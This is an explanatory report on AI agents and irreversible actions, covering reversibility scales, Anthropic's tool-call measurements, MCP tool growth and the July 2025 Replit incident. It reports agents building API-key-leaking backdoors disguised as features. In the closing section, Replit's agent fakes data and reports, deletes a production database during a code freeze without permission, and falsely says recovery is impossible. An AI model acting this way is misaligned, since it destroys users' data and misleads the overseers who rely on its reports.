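# Are AI agents moving from reversible tasks to actions that are hard to undo?

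## What makes an agent's action hard to undo

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions as well as produce text. It can explain how to claim travel expenses, as a chatbot can, but it can also read the photographed receipts, enter the amounts and submit the claim through the company's software. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, until it has finished or needs a person. Each request the agent makes to a piece of software, such as to read a file, run a command or send a payment, is a tool call.

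Agents get many of their tools from programs called MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard since November 2024. The MCP documentation gives querying a database as an example of what such a tool does. That database may be a test copy or part of a production system, the live software and data that customers depend on.

Agents began by drafting text, answering support questions and suggesting code, where a person can usually correct a mistake before it matters. Some can now change live databases, spend money, enter into contracts and control machines. The harm from a mistake in these tasks depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. That often depends on the arrangements around the action, such as who kept a copy, who has the authority to use it, and who has already seen the result.

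### Reversibility, stakes, autonomy and permission

People can easily confuse how hard an action is to undo with how dangerous it is, how independently the agent took it, or whether the agent had permission.

Reversibility is the extent to which someone can put an action right afterwards, through restoration or compensation. Restoration brings back exactly the state that existed before. Compensation, such as a refund, makes up for most of the effect but leaves a difference. An action is irreversible when whoever took it has no means of restoring the earlier state or providing acceptable compensation. Stakes are how much harm the action can do if it is wrong, whether or not anyone can undo it.

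Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. Permission is what the agent's user or operator lets it do. According to Anthropic, users of Claude's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Permission doesn't determine whether an action can be undone. For example, permission to delete files covers both a spare duplicate and the only copy.

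Some data show that riskier actions are not always more autonomous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are one model's rough comparative judgements, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but the two examples still suggest that risk and autonomy need separate measures.

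### What databases taught about undoing

Computer scientists were working on how to undo actions long before language models existed. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. If the transaction fails, the system can and must undo a "protected" action, such as an ordinary change to a record. It does not need to undo an "unprotected" action, such as work on a temporary file. Nothing can undo a "real" action once it has happened, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

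Gray also described how to correct a mistake discovered after a transaction has gone through. If an employer has underpaid someone, it runs a second transaction that pays the rest. He called this a compensating transaction and compared it to bookkeeping, where an accountant adds a correcting entry rather than changing existing ones. A word processor can instead restore old values because it keeps a journal of them, as Gray explained in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine. A journal can't undo a physical action such as drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

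*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) made compensation a general technique. It proposed splitting a long transaction that holds up others into a sequence of shorter ones, called a "saga", that other work can run between. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. An agent's task is much like a saga. It might book a flight, then book a hotel, then email the client, in separate systems with no shared way to undo the steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, one of several recent systems that borrow the idea. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

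*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives a clear example of what compensation can leave behind. A customer returns some goods and the shop refunds the price. But the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it reverses those effects too. The database ends up consistent, but perhaps not in the state it would have reached without the sale.

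### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, 17 November 2026) turns these distinctions into a scale for agents' tool calls. It assesses each call from the position of a "principal", the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools count towards undoing it.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes within the declared boundary | Act alone |
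| R1 | Restorable | The prior state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
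| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing suffices: the action disclosed information, destroyed something beyond recovery, or had another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. First, a full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. For example, it may contain exactly what was in a customer's record before the change, but the agent's operator may have no way to put it back.

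Each call takes the class of its worst applicable effect, so a call that edits a private file and also notifies a newspaper belongs in R4. The class describes what a call does when it succeeds as requested, so the scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools.

The definitions are so far more useful than the labels that Waghmare and Sufi have given to real tools. The labels in their registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, are drafts they prepared with AI assistance. The only human check was by Sufi, who mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, his ratings matched the drafts for only 75 of 148 tools, and nearly all the others were higher. Of the 31 tools that the registry marks as restorable (R1), he kept one in that class. Part of the disagreement is about two of the three conditions for R1, which concern who counts as able to carry out the recovery and whether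 an outsider might have seen the change. People who agree on the definition of R1 may still disagree about almost every tool given that label.

### A rival scale, and the reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) presents a similar scale, though it studies what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is halfway through a task. Its four classes are idempotent (I), for actions such as reading a file that leave the world unchanged; reversible (R), for actions with an exact inverse; compensable (K); and irreversible (X), for actions where no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. None of these classes corresponds directly to R3.

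The two scales classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 because the reader cannot unread it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which classifies the actions of agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, takes a similar view to Zhai and colleagues and treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Both positions make sense for their purposes, since a correction may be enough when a user's plans change but does nothing for a leaked salary list. Any count of "irreversible" actions therefore depends heavily on the convention chosen.

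Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (tools available for T in class I or R) ÷ (all tools available for T)

An agent with nine tools that only read and one that sends payments has a ratio of 0.9. The ratio depends only on which tools the agent has, so it stays at 0.9 whether the agent pays once or a thousand times. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n that are hard or impossible to undo, where ρ is the ratio. This assumes that the agent calls its riskier tools at least in proportion to their number, and an agent that mostly reads files will fall well below the estimate. The gap between the share of risky tools and the share of risky calls can be large. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 21.5% of tools are R4, while Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, though the two figures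 use different definitions and cover different tools.

The main argument still holds, because a better model or a longer plan cannot reverse a payment that has settled. Someone has to change the tools, either by adding a way to cancel or by moving the irreversible step to the end of the task.

### Five actions, classified

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to five common actions. The assignments are an illustration and do not come from their registry.

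| Action | Arrangements around it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a saved file | The agent's operator holds the full earlier version and can write it back; no outsider has seen the edit | R1 |
| | No earlier version survives | R4 |
| Deleting a database | A test copy, with a complete backup that the operator can load | R1 |
| | A production database, with a complete separate backup | R3 |
| | No separate backup | R4 |
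| Paying by card | The seller's terms guarantee a refund for a known fee | R2 |
| | A refund depends on the seller or the bank agreeing | R3 |
| | The money has settled and nobody will return it | R4 |
| Emailing a customer | Any | R4 |
| Opening a valve | Whatever flowed through is still contained | R3 |
| | It has escaped beyond recovery | R4 |

The deletion command can be identical in all three database rows. A backup helps only if it is stored separately, so that the deletion doesn't remove it too. Even a complete backup doesn't make deleting a production database R1, because the outage changes availability and customers have already experienced it. A nightly backup is worse because it lacks anything customers entered after it ran. If those entries exist nowhere else, losing them is R4, even if everything else is restored.

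Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase changes other people have made since, as Waghmare and Sufi showed with four small text files. Copying back the saved version worked every time if nobody had touched the file after the agent's edit, but if someone had changed another paragraph, it erased that person's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. They found the same problem in SQLite, a small database program, where dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added.

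A card payment can never be R1, because the payee has received the money, which breaks the third condition. A promised refund does not automatically make it R2, because Waghmare and Sufi require evidence that the remaining consequences are bounded. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Closing the valve again returns the handle to its old position but does not bring back the fluid that has passed through. Waghmare and Sufi place all changes of physical state in R3, which may seem harsh for a valve on a closed water loop.

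Even for closing a browser tab, whether the action can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text editor on the page. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a richer editor was lost in all three.

A tool's label therefore cannot establish whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels have no field for whether a backup exists or who may restore it. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's official blog, also warns that an untrusted server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

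### Harm that an undo does not reach

Suppose an agent switches off a gas alarm at noon and switches it back on at one o'clock. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exact inverse, so the action is reversible on their scale, whatever happened in the building during that hour. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would probably place it in R3, as a change of availability. They warn, however, that even a compensable action can do serious harm before it is compensated, and they do not present their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

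In Anthropic's scores, deploying bug fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6 for risk, although a team that has kept the previous version can often restore it within minutes. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. A reminder sent to anyone outside the organisation is R4, the same level as deleting a company's only customer database, but it is likely to do no more than annoy someone. A rise in the share of irreversible tool calls could therefore mean that agents have started closing accounts and moving money, or only that they are sending more reminders.

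## How many of one million Claude tool calls were irreversible

In the February 2026 study that produced the risk and autonomy scores above, Anthropic also found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. This is one direct estimate of how often agents take such actions.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API between late 2025 and early 2026. Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. It has thousands of customers, so it covers a wider range of work than Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic studied individual tool calls because it sees API requests separately and can't reliably join them into sessions.

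### How Claude judged the calls

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading customers' data, so Claude rated each call, using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. It scored risk from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was working independently.

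Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level because it wanted Claude to be able to weigh factors the researchers hadn't thought of. As a result, the scores are only comparative. A call scored 4 is probably riskier than one scored 2, but neither score corresponds to an amount of money or a degree of injury.

Anthropic sorts similar tool calls into groups it calls clusters. It has described a similar procedure for Anthropic Insights, a research tool it began piloting with outside groups in February 2026. In Insights, Claude answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation in a sample, and the tool groups the open-ended answers by similarity.

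Averages reveal little about rare accidents. If 99 calls in a cluster score 3 and one scores 10, the cluster's average is 3.07. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so even dangerous work, such as running a chemical plant, would not appear if only one or two companies used Claude for it.

### What the agents were doing

Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of the calls, back-office automation for 9.1%, and marketing, sales and finance for between 4.0% and 4.4% each. These shares are from Anthropic's chart, as repeated in Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post.

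Software's share of agent tasks is probably smaller than its share of tool calls, because drawing calls at random favours work that takes many calls. Anthropic gives programming, with its repeated file edits, as an example. An agent that makes 200 calls to fix a bug adds 100 times as many calls to the pool as one that settles an invoice in two. These figures therefore don't fully support the headline of The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

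The table shows five of the clusters that Anthropic picked out for high risk or high autonomy. The last column is an illustration and not part of the study.

| What the agents did | Mean risk | Mean autonomy | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built backdoors that leak API keys (the passwords programs use), disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 | The owner can remove the code and replace the key, but not recover data already taken with it |
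| Moved metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 | Someone can move a container back, but not reverse a fire |
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users who asked | 4.4 | 3.2 | Nobody can recall a record that the wrong person has read |
| Deployed fixes to production web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | The team can usually restore the old version, but not the time customers lost |
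| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | A second trade can reverse the position, perhaps at a worse price |

Several of these clusters may not show real actions. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations of how the model behaves. It also cannot tell whether anyone executed the trades Claude ordered.

The trading cluster shows how much risk and reversibility can differ. A completed cryptocurrency trade is normally final, and the agents appeared to place these trades with little human direction. Yet Claude rated the cluster as less risky than showing a medical record to a user who had asked for it. It may have judged that the sums were small or the trades were simulated.

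Anthropic concluded that people were using agents in risky fields, but not yet at scale. Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy, and the riskiest tended to involve security, financial transactions or medical information.

### What the 0.8% counts

Of one million calls, 0.8% is about 8,000. Sampling error would typically change that percentage by less than 0.02 percentage points. The much bigger uncertainties are what Claude counted as irreversible and how often it misclassified calls.

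In its post on the study, Anthropic gives one example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, and leaves the exact definition to a separate appendix. Most emails to customers can do little harm, so 0.8% isn't the share of high-stakes calls, though some of the 8,000 calls may have been serious.

Anthropic's treatment of email is closer to Waghmare and Sufi's than to Zhai and colleagues'. The wording of the question could change the count considerably. *POLAR* reproduces a prompt, used for comparison with its own method, that tells a model to answer in one word whether a tool call "cannot be undone or compensated after execution". Under that wording, a payment that the seller will refund is reversible, and an email that the agent can correct may be too.

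POLAR scores reversibility by degree. A step with an exact inverse keeps its full score, a step the agent can only compensate for loses part of it, and a step with an effect outside the system scores zero. Anthropic's single percentage doesn't show how many calls could only be compensated for.

Small error rates also matter a great deal when a category is rare. Suppose Claude recognises a share s of the irreversible calls and wrongly flags a share f of all the others. If it flags a share q of the whole sample, the true share p is:

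p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Claude flagged 0.8% of the calls as irreversible (q = 0.008). If it missed half of the irreversible calls and raised no false alarms (s = 0.5, f = 0), the true share would be 1.6%. If it caught every irreversible call but wrongly flagged one in 200 of the others (s = 1, f = 0.005), the true share would be 0.3%.

Those error rates are invented, but judgements of reversibility do vary a lot. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings differed from tool makers' own labels, converted to the same scale, for 118 of 481 tools. That comparison covers tools, not calls, so it can't be used to estimate s and f, but it does make near-perfect agreement seem unlikely. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, and the only errors its post describes concern human involvement.

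The remaining 99.2% may include calls whose effects Claude couldn't judge, since it could answer "not inferable", so they weren't necessarily all reversible. Anthropic's summary that most agent actions are reversible is plausible, given how much of the work was programming, but the 0.8% figure shows only that Claude judged few calls to be irreversible.

### From single calls to whole tasks

Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks could include one. If every task took 100 calls, a rate of 0.8% would mean an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per task. If no task had more than one, 80% of tasks would include an irreversible call. But if the irreversible calls were concentrated in tasks that consisted of nothing else, such as sending emails, the share of tasks could be as low as 0.8%. Anthropic can't tell what the actual share is, because it can't link the calls into tasks.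 Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended would learn more from the share of tasks than from the share of calls.

Judging calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might copy a settings file containing a private key from an old project into a new one, and later publish the new project. Together the two calls expose the key to strangers, but the copying looks harmless because the project hasn't been published yet. Claude could recognise the problem at the second call only if the conversation so far showed what was in the file.

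Sometimes even a single call has an effect that is hard to see from the call itself. In a March letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic (2026) gave examples of agents that cause harm without exceeding their permissions. In one, an agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A judge could easily mistake this for an ordinary reversible edit, although the recipient may already have read the message.

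In another of the letter's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either. Each deletion appears to follow the instruction, so a judge looking for explicit human direction might score the agent low on autonomy even though it deleted emails the user didn't mean to delete.

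### Whether a person was involved

Anthropic estimated that 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way. It also found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

The share of calls with some human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or autonomously finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who in Claude Code auto-approve and interrupt more often than newcomers.

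These estimates of human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. In its manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a tool call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering it, as when an agent moderates someone's message. Anthropic also acknowledges that the estimates may miss some human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

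Human involvement may also be minimal. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time some stop paying close attention to what they approve. In another study of the same product, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, which include choosing the commands to run. Someone can therefore set the goal of a task but play no part in choosing the command that deletes a file.

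None of these percentages is for irreversible calls alone. About 27% of the sample, or 270,000 calls, had no apparent human involvement, and these could include all, some or none of the 8,000 irreversible calls. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, about 2,200 of them had no human involvement. The real number could be lower, because companies may watch such actions more closely, or higher, because routine emails to customers are an obvious thing to automate. Anthropic presumably has the data to break down irreversible calls by human involvement.

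### One measurement and no trend

Anthropic's sample covers a single period, so it can't show whether agents are moving towards irreversible actions. Anthropic said in the post that it planned to extend the analysis over time, and in the March letter it called long-running usage data essential for policy. But as of December 2026, it does not appear to have published a second count, and no other developer appears to have published a comparable one.

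Anthropic's later publications cover related questions. The June edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) breaks down API data by month, which suggests that a monthly count of irreversible calls is feasible. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how well people oversee agents, but it covers only agents on Anthropic's own systems, not those on its customers' systems.

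Even with a second count, a rise would be hard to interpret. Software engineering made up half of the first sample, and the post gives no separate rate for each field. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the rate in the other half was 1.6%. As agents spread into customer service and sales, where much of the work is writing to people, the overall share could rise because the mix of work had changed, even if no company had given its agents a more dangerous job.

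The share could also fall while the number of irreversible actions grew. If total calls doubled and the irreversible share dropped to 0.6%, there would be 50% more irreversible calls than before. A useful repeat of the study would therefore need to report the total number of calls and separate the irreversible ones by stakes. It would also need to run the old and new judging models on the same calls, because a newer version of Claude might classify them differently.

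There is some evidence of change over time in the tools that developers offer to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 public MCP tools and the growth in action tools, which change something outside the agent.

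## Public agent tools from 2024 to 2026

Action tools made up 27% of downloads of public agent tools in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, calculated these figures for *How are AI agents used?*. No other public series appears to cover so many tools for so long. The series is good evidence that agents are moving from reading to acting, but much weaker evidence that their actions have higher stakes.

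### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. He added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, which brought the total to 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, documentation, unrelated code and servers that didn't clearly describe their tools, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each project was a real server and extracted its tools from the project's README page, so the catalogue records what developers say their tools do.

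The same model then used each tool's name, description and inputs to sort it into one of three groups, which Stein took from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read data, for example by querying a database or searching the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse or plan. Action tools include those for logging in, clicking through websites, running code, editing files, making phone calls and moving a robotic arm.

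To check the sorting, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. On the same question, Stein measured their agreement with each other at 0.7 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

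The people and Claude agreed much less on whether a server is general-purpose, meaning it gives the agent an open environment, such as the whole web or a whole computer, instead of one narrow service. They matched 72% of the time, and the kappa was only 0.3.

Random sorting errors would usually make a trend look smaller than it is. If Claude recognises 81% of action tools and wrongly labels 19% of the others as action tools, the correction used earlier for irreversible calls gives a true rise from 13% to 74%, compared with the observed rise from 27% to 65%. But this assumes that errors average out over many tools, and downloads are too concentrated for that. On npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, 13 servers accounted for 79% of the downloads that Stein counted. A mistake about one of those servers could noticeably change the result.

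### The move from reading to acting

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public tools in the catalogue | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

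The institute's summary, also called *How are AI agents used?*, gives a starting figure of 24% for action tools, but the difference is small compared with the rise.

Most of the rise came from tools that control a web browser or a computer. Early growth in action tools came mainly from connections to particular programs. People later began downloading more general tools, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a browser. Registered companies published only 8,469 of the tools, but their servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so a few widely used products account for much of the trend.

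The mix of tools people installed changed more than the mix developers published. General-purpose servers stayed at around 21% of published servers while their share of downloads grew. Among published tools, 36% are action tools and about half only read data.

An action in this sense may have no lasting effect. Editing a file, clicking a link and running a calculation in a sandbox (a sealed-off space where code can't affect anything else) all count. Many of these actions would be R0 or R1 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. A 65% share for action tools is therefore consistent with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of Claude's tool calls appeared irreversible. Stein suggests that future versions of the classification could record how reversible and consequential an action is.

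### What a download counts

Download data exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, those on npm or PyPI, its Python equivalent. A download is an installation and may lead to thousands of tool calls or none. Someone who installs a server once and uses it for a year adds one download, while a company that sets up a new virtual machine for each job could add hundreds.

The data also leave out many remote servers and the ready-made connections in products such as Claude's app. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Smithery separately counts how often people use its servers. IT tools made up about 80% of that use in 2025, compared with 90% of downloads, which suggests that the download figures overrepresent programmers.

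The tools programmers try can still be an early sign of wider use. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

Stein had download counts for each server but not for each tool, so he counted one installation as one use of every tool on the server, which gives extra weight to servers with many tools. Suppose one server has five tools that only read data and another has 15 tools, 12 of which take actions. If 1,000 people install each server, action tools receive 60% of the counted uses, even if everyone who installed the larger server only wanted to read web pages.

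The figures for the early months are also uncertain because Stein collected the list of tools only once, on 1 October 2025, for servers created before that month. The 27% for November 2024 therefore combines that month's downloads with descriptions written up to 11 months later. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tracked successive versions of MCP servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. If servers tended to gain action tools during 2025, the true starting share was below 27% and the rise was steeper, whereas the rise was smaller if they tended to lose them.

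The data include no private tools. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection on GitHub. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and the missing private tools probably matter most for the highest-stakes actions.

The safest reading is that developers have increasingly installed software that lets agents operate browsers and computers. This is a move towards agents taking actions, although the 65% figure does not measure what share of agents' work consists of actions.

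### Stakes inferred from people's jobs

To estimate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. Claude matched each tool to one of 18,796 tasks by choosing one of 12 broad areas, then a group of tasks within it, and then a single task. Each tool then received the score of the occupation its task belonged to, taken from a survey that asks workers what effect their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treated scores below 50 out of 100 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

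Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Stein found some tools for high-stakes work, including managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but relatively few outside finance. Accountants, financial managers and some other financial occupations had more action tools than their stakes scores would predict. However, Stein's prediction curve explained only about 3% of the variation in tool numbers between occupations, so stakes were a very weak predictor.

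A larger problem is that each tool takes its score from an occupation, and that score may not fit the tool. Some medical tools that process images get the score of a medical occupation, even though they can't authorise a prescription. A tool that deletes databases may get the medium score of a systems administrator, even if it has access to a company's only copy of its customer records.

General-purpose tools make the problem worse because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or to approve a transfer on a bank's website, and the tool has the same score in both cases. As these tools spread, the stakes of agents' actions could rise without any change in the scores. Stein expects the tracking of tools to then reveal less and less about what agents do in particular industries.

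### Servers that can make payments

The study's finance ratings come closest to measuring a move to high-stakes actions. Claude rated each server's payment powers from 0 to 4. A server scored 1 if it could only show information, such as past payments, and 2 if it could create a payment request or link. It scored 3 if it could pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and 4 if it could make the payment directly, as with a transfer of cryptocurrency. People who repeated the rating agreed with Claude 83% of the time.

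The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the catalogue. Stein describes them in the text as servers that can execute payments, but in the chart's caption as servers with any payment tools. If the count includes servers that scored 1 or 2, fewer than 1,578 could move money.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments did not become a larger share of the catalogue.

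It also became easier to build a server. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A developer could therefore publish a payment server with little effort, even if no one wanted it. Among the remotely hosted servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* followed, the share that worked also fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

Stein found that downloads of payment servers also grew, so interest wasn't limited to the people who wrote them. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is especially hard to reverse. But neither count measures how much money agents sent, or whether they sent any. Both depend on the limits in the payment systems.

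The AI Security Institute developed this monitoring with the Bank of England, and Stein presents it as an early warning that regulators can follow up with interviews and usage data. It suits that purpose well because a rough count of new payment tools is enough for a regulator to decide which companies to question. Estimating likely losses would require the number and size of the payments.

### What people hand to coding agents

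Usage data from AI companies reflect what agents do more directly, but they cover fewer products and shorter periods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It is also the source of the earlier figures on who makes planning and execution decisions. A model classified each session as one of nine kinds of work.

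The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. This is direct evidence of more deployment and operations work, but it does not measure risky actions, because the category includes both reading a log and releasing a new version to every customer. The share spent writing documents and analysing data grew more, from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

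Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, using job postings as a guide. The estimated value of the average session rose by about 25%. Sessions spent operating software rose by 34%, so this work became more common and more valuable.

A task's price is a poor measure of the harm it could do. A freelancer might change one setting on a production server in five minutes and take an online shop offline for an afternoon. A detailed market report could cost thousands of dollars and do little harm. Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

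The study also covers only interactive sessions, where a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says other uses make up a substantial share of activity. The study probably leaves out companies that let agents deploy software automatically, with nobody watching each step.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

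This shows that people were handing over longer tasks, but the size of the increase is uncertain. A model estimated the times from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The measure also rises when people send more requests, so heavier use could account for part of the increase even if the mix of requests stayed the same. If one request in 1,000 is an eight-hour task, someone who sends 20 requests in a month has about a 2% chance of sending at least one such task, while someone who sends 300 has about a 26% chance.

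"Engineering operations" was one of the most common categories of Codex work in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. The category includes releasing software, configuring production systems and investigating outages, but also saving code changes and setting up a programmer's own machine, where mistakes are usually easy to fix. Johnston and colleagues report the mix of tasks only for that period, so their data can't show whether operations work was growing.

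OpenAI's later figures point mostly to growth in other kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales between February and mid-2026, compared with fivefold in engineering. Many of these departments started with few users. In a post on office work, OpenAI reported that the fastest-growing tasks among non-developers were data analysis, research and creating documents. A contract drafted by an agent can do serious harm if someone signs it unread, but a person has a chance to correct it first.

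All these usage figures come from companies that sell the agents, and as The Next Web pointed out about the Codex study, OpenAI has a financial interest in promoting the product it measured. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) offers a rare measurement from outside those companies, on a computing cluster that researchers share. Agents made up 19.5% of the users observed there but submitted 55.8% of the jobs (programs queued to run on the cluster). The agents included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so the pattern wasn't specific to one company's product. An unnecessary job can often be cancelled, but the computing time it has already used can't be recovered, and other researchers may have waited longer to run their own jobs.

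## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and then told him, wrongly, that it couldn't be recovered. Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for people building software companies. He was trying out Replit, a website where people create apps by describing them to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. His day-by-day posts make the case useful, since usage figures can't show what happens when an agent damages a live system or whether anyone can repair it.

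### Nine days with the agent

Lemkin was using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts, and he was enthusiastic at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote on 12 July that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and later called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

On 17 July, his eighth day according to TechTarget, he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports. He also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program. One of the agent's later messages cites the rule in replit.md, a file of instructions for the agent, as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

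On 18 July Lemkin returned to find the database empty. The agent first told him that something must have cleared the data since his last login, in a message quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025). When he pressed it, the agent replied that it had run a database command without permission. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked.

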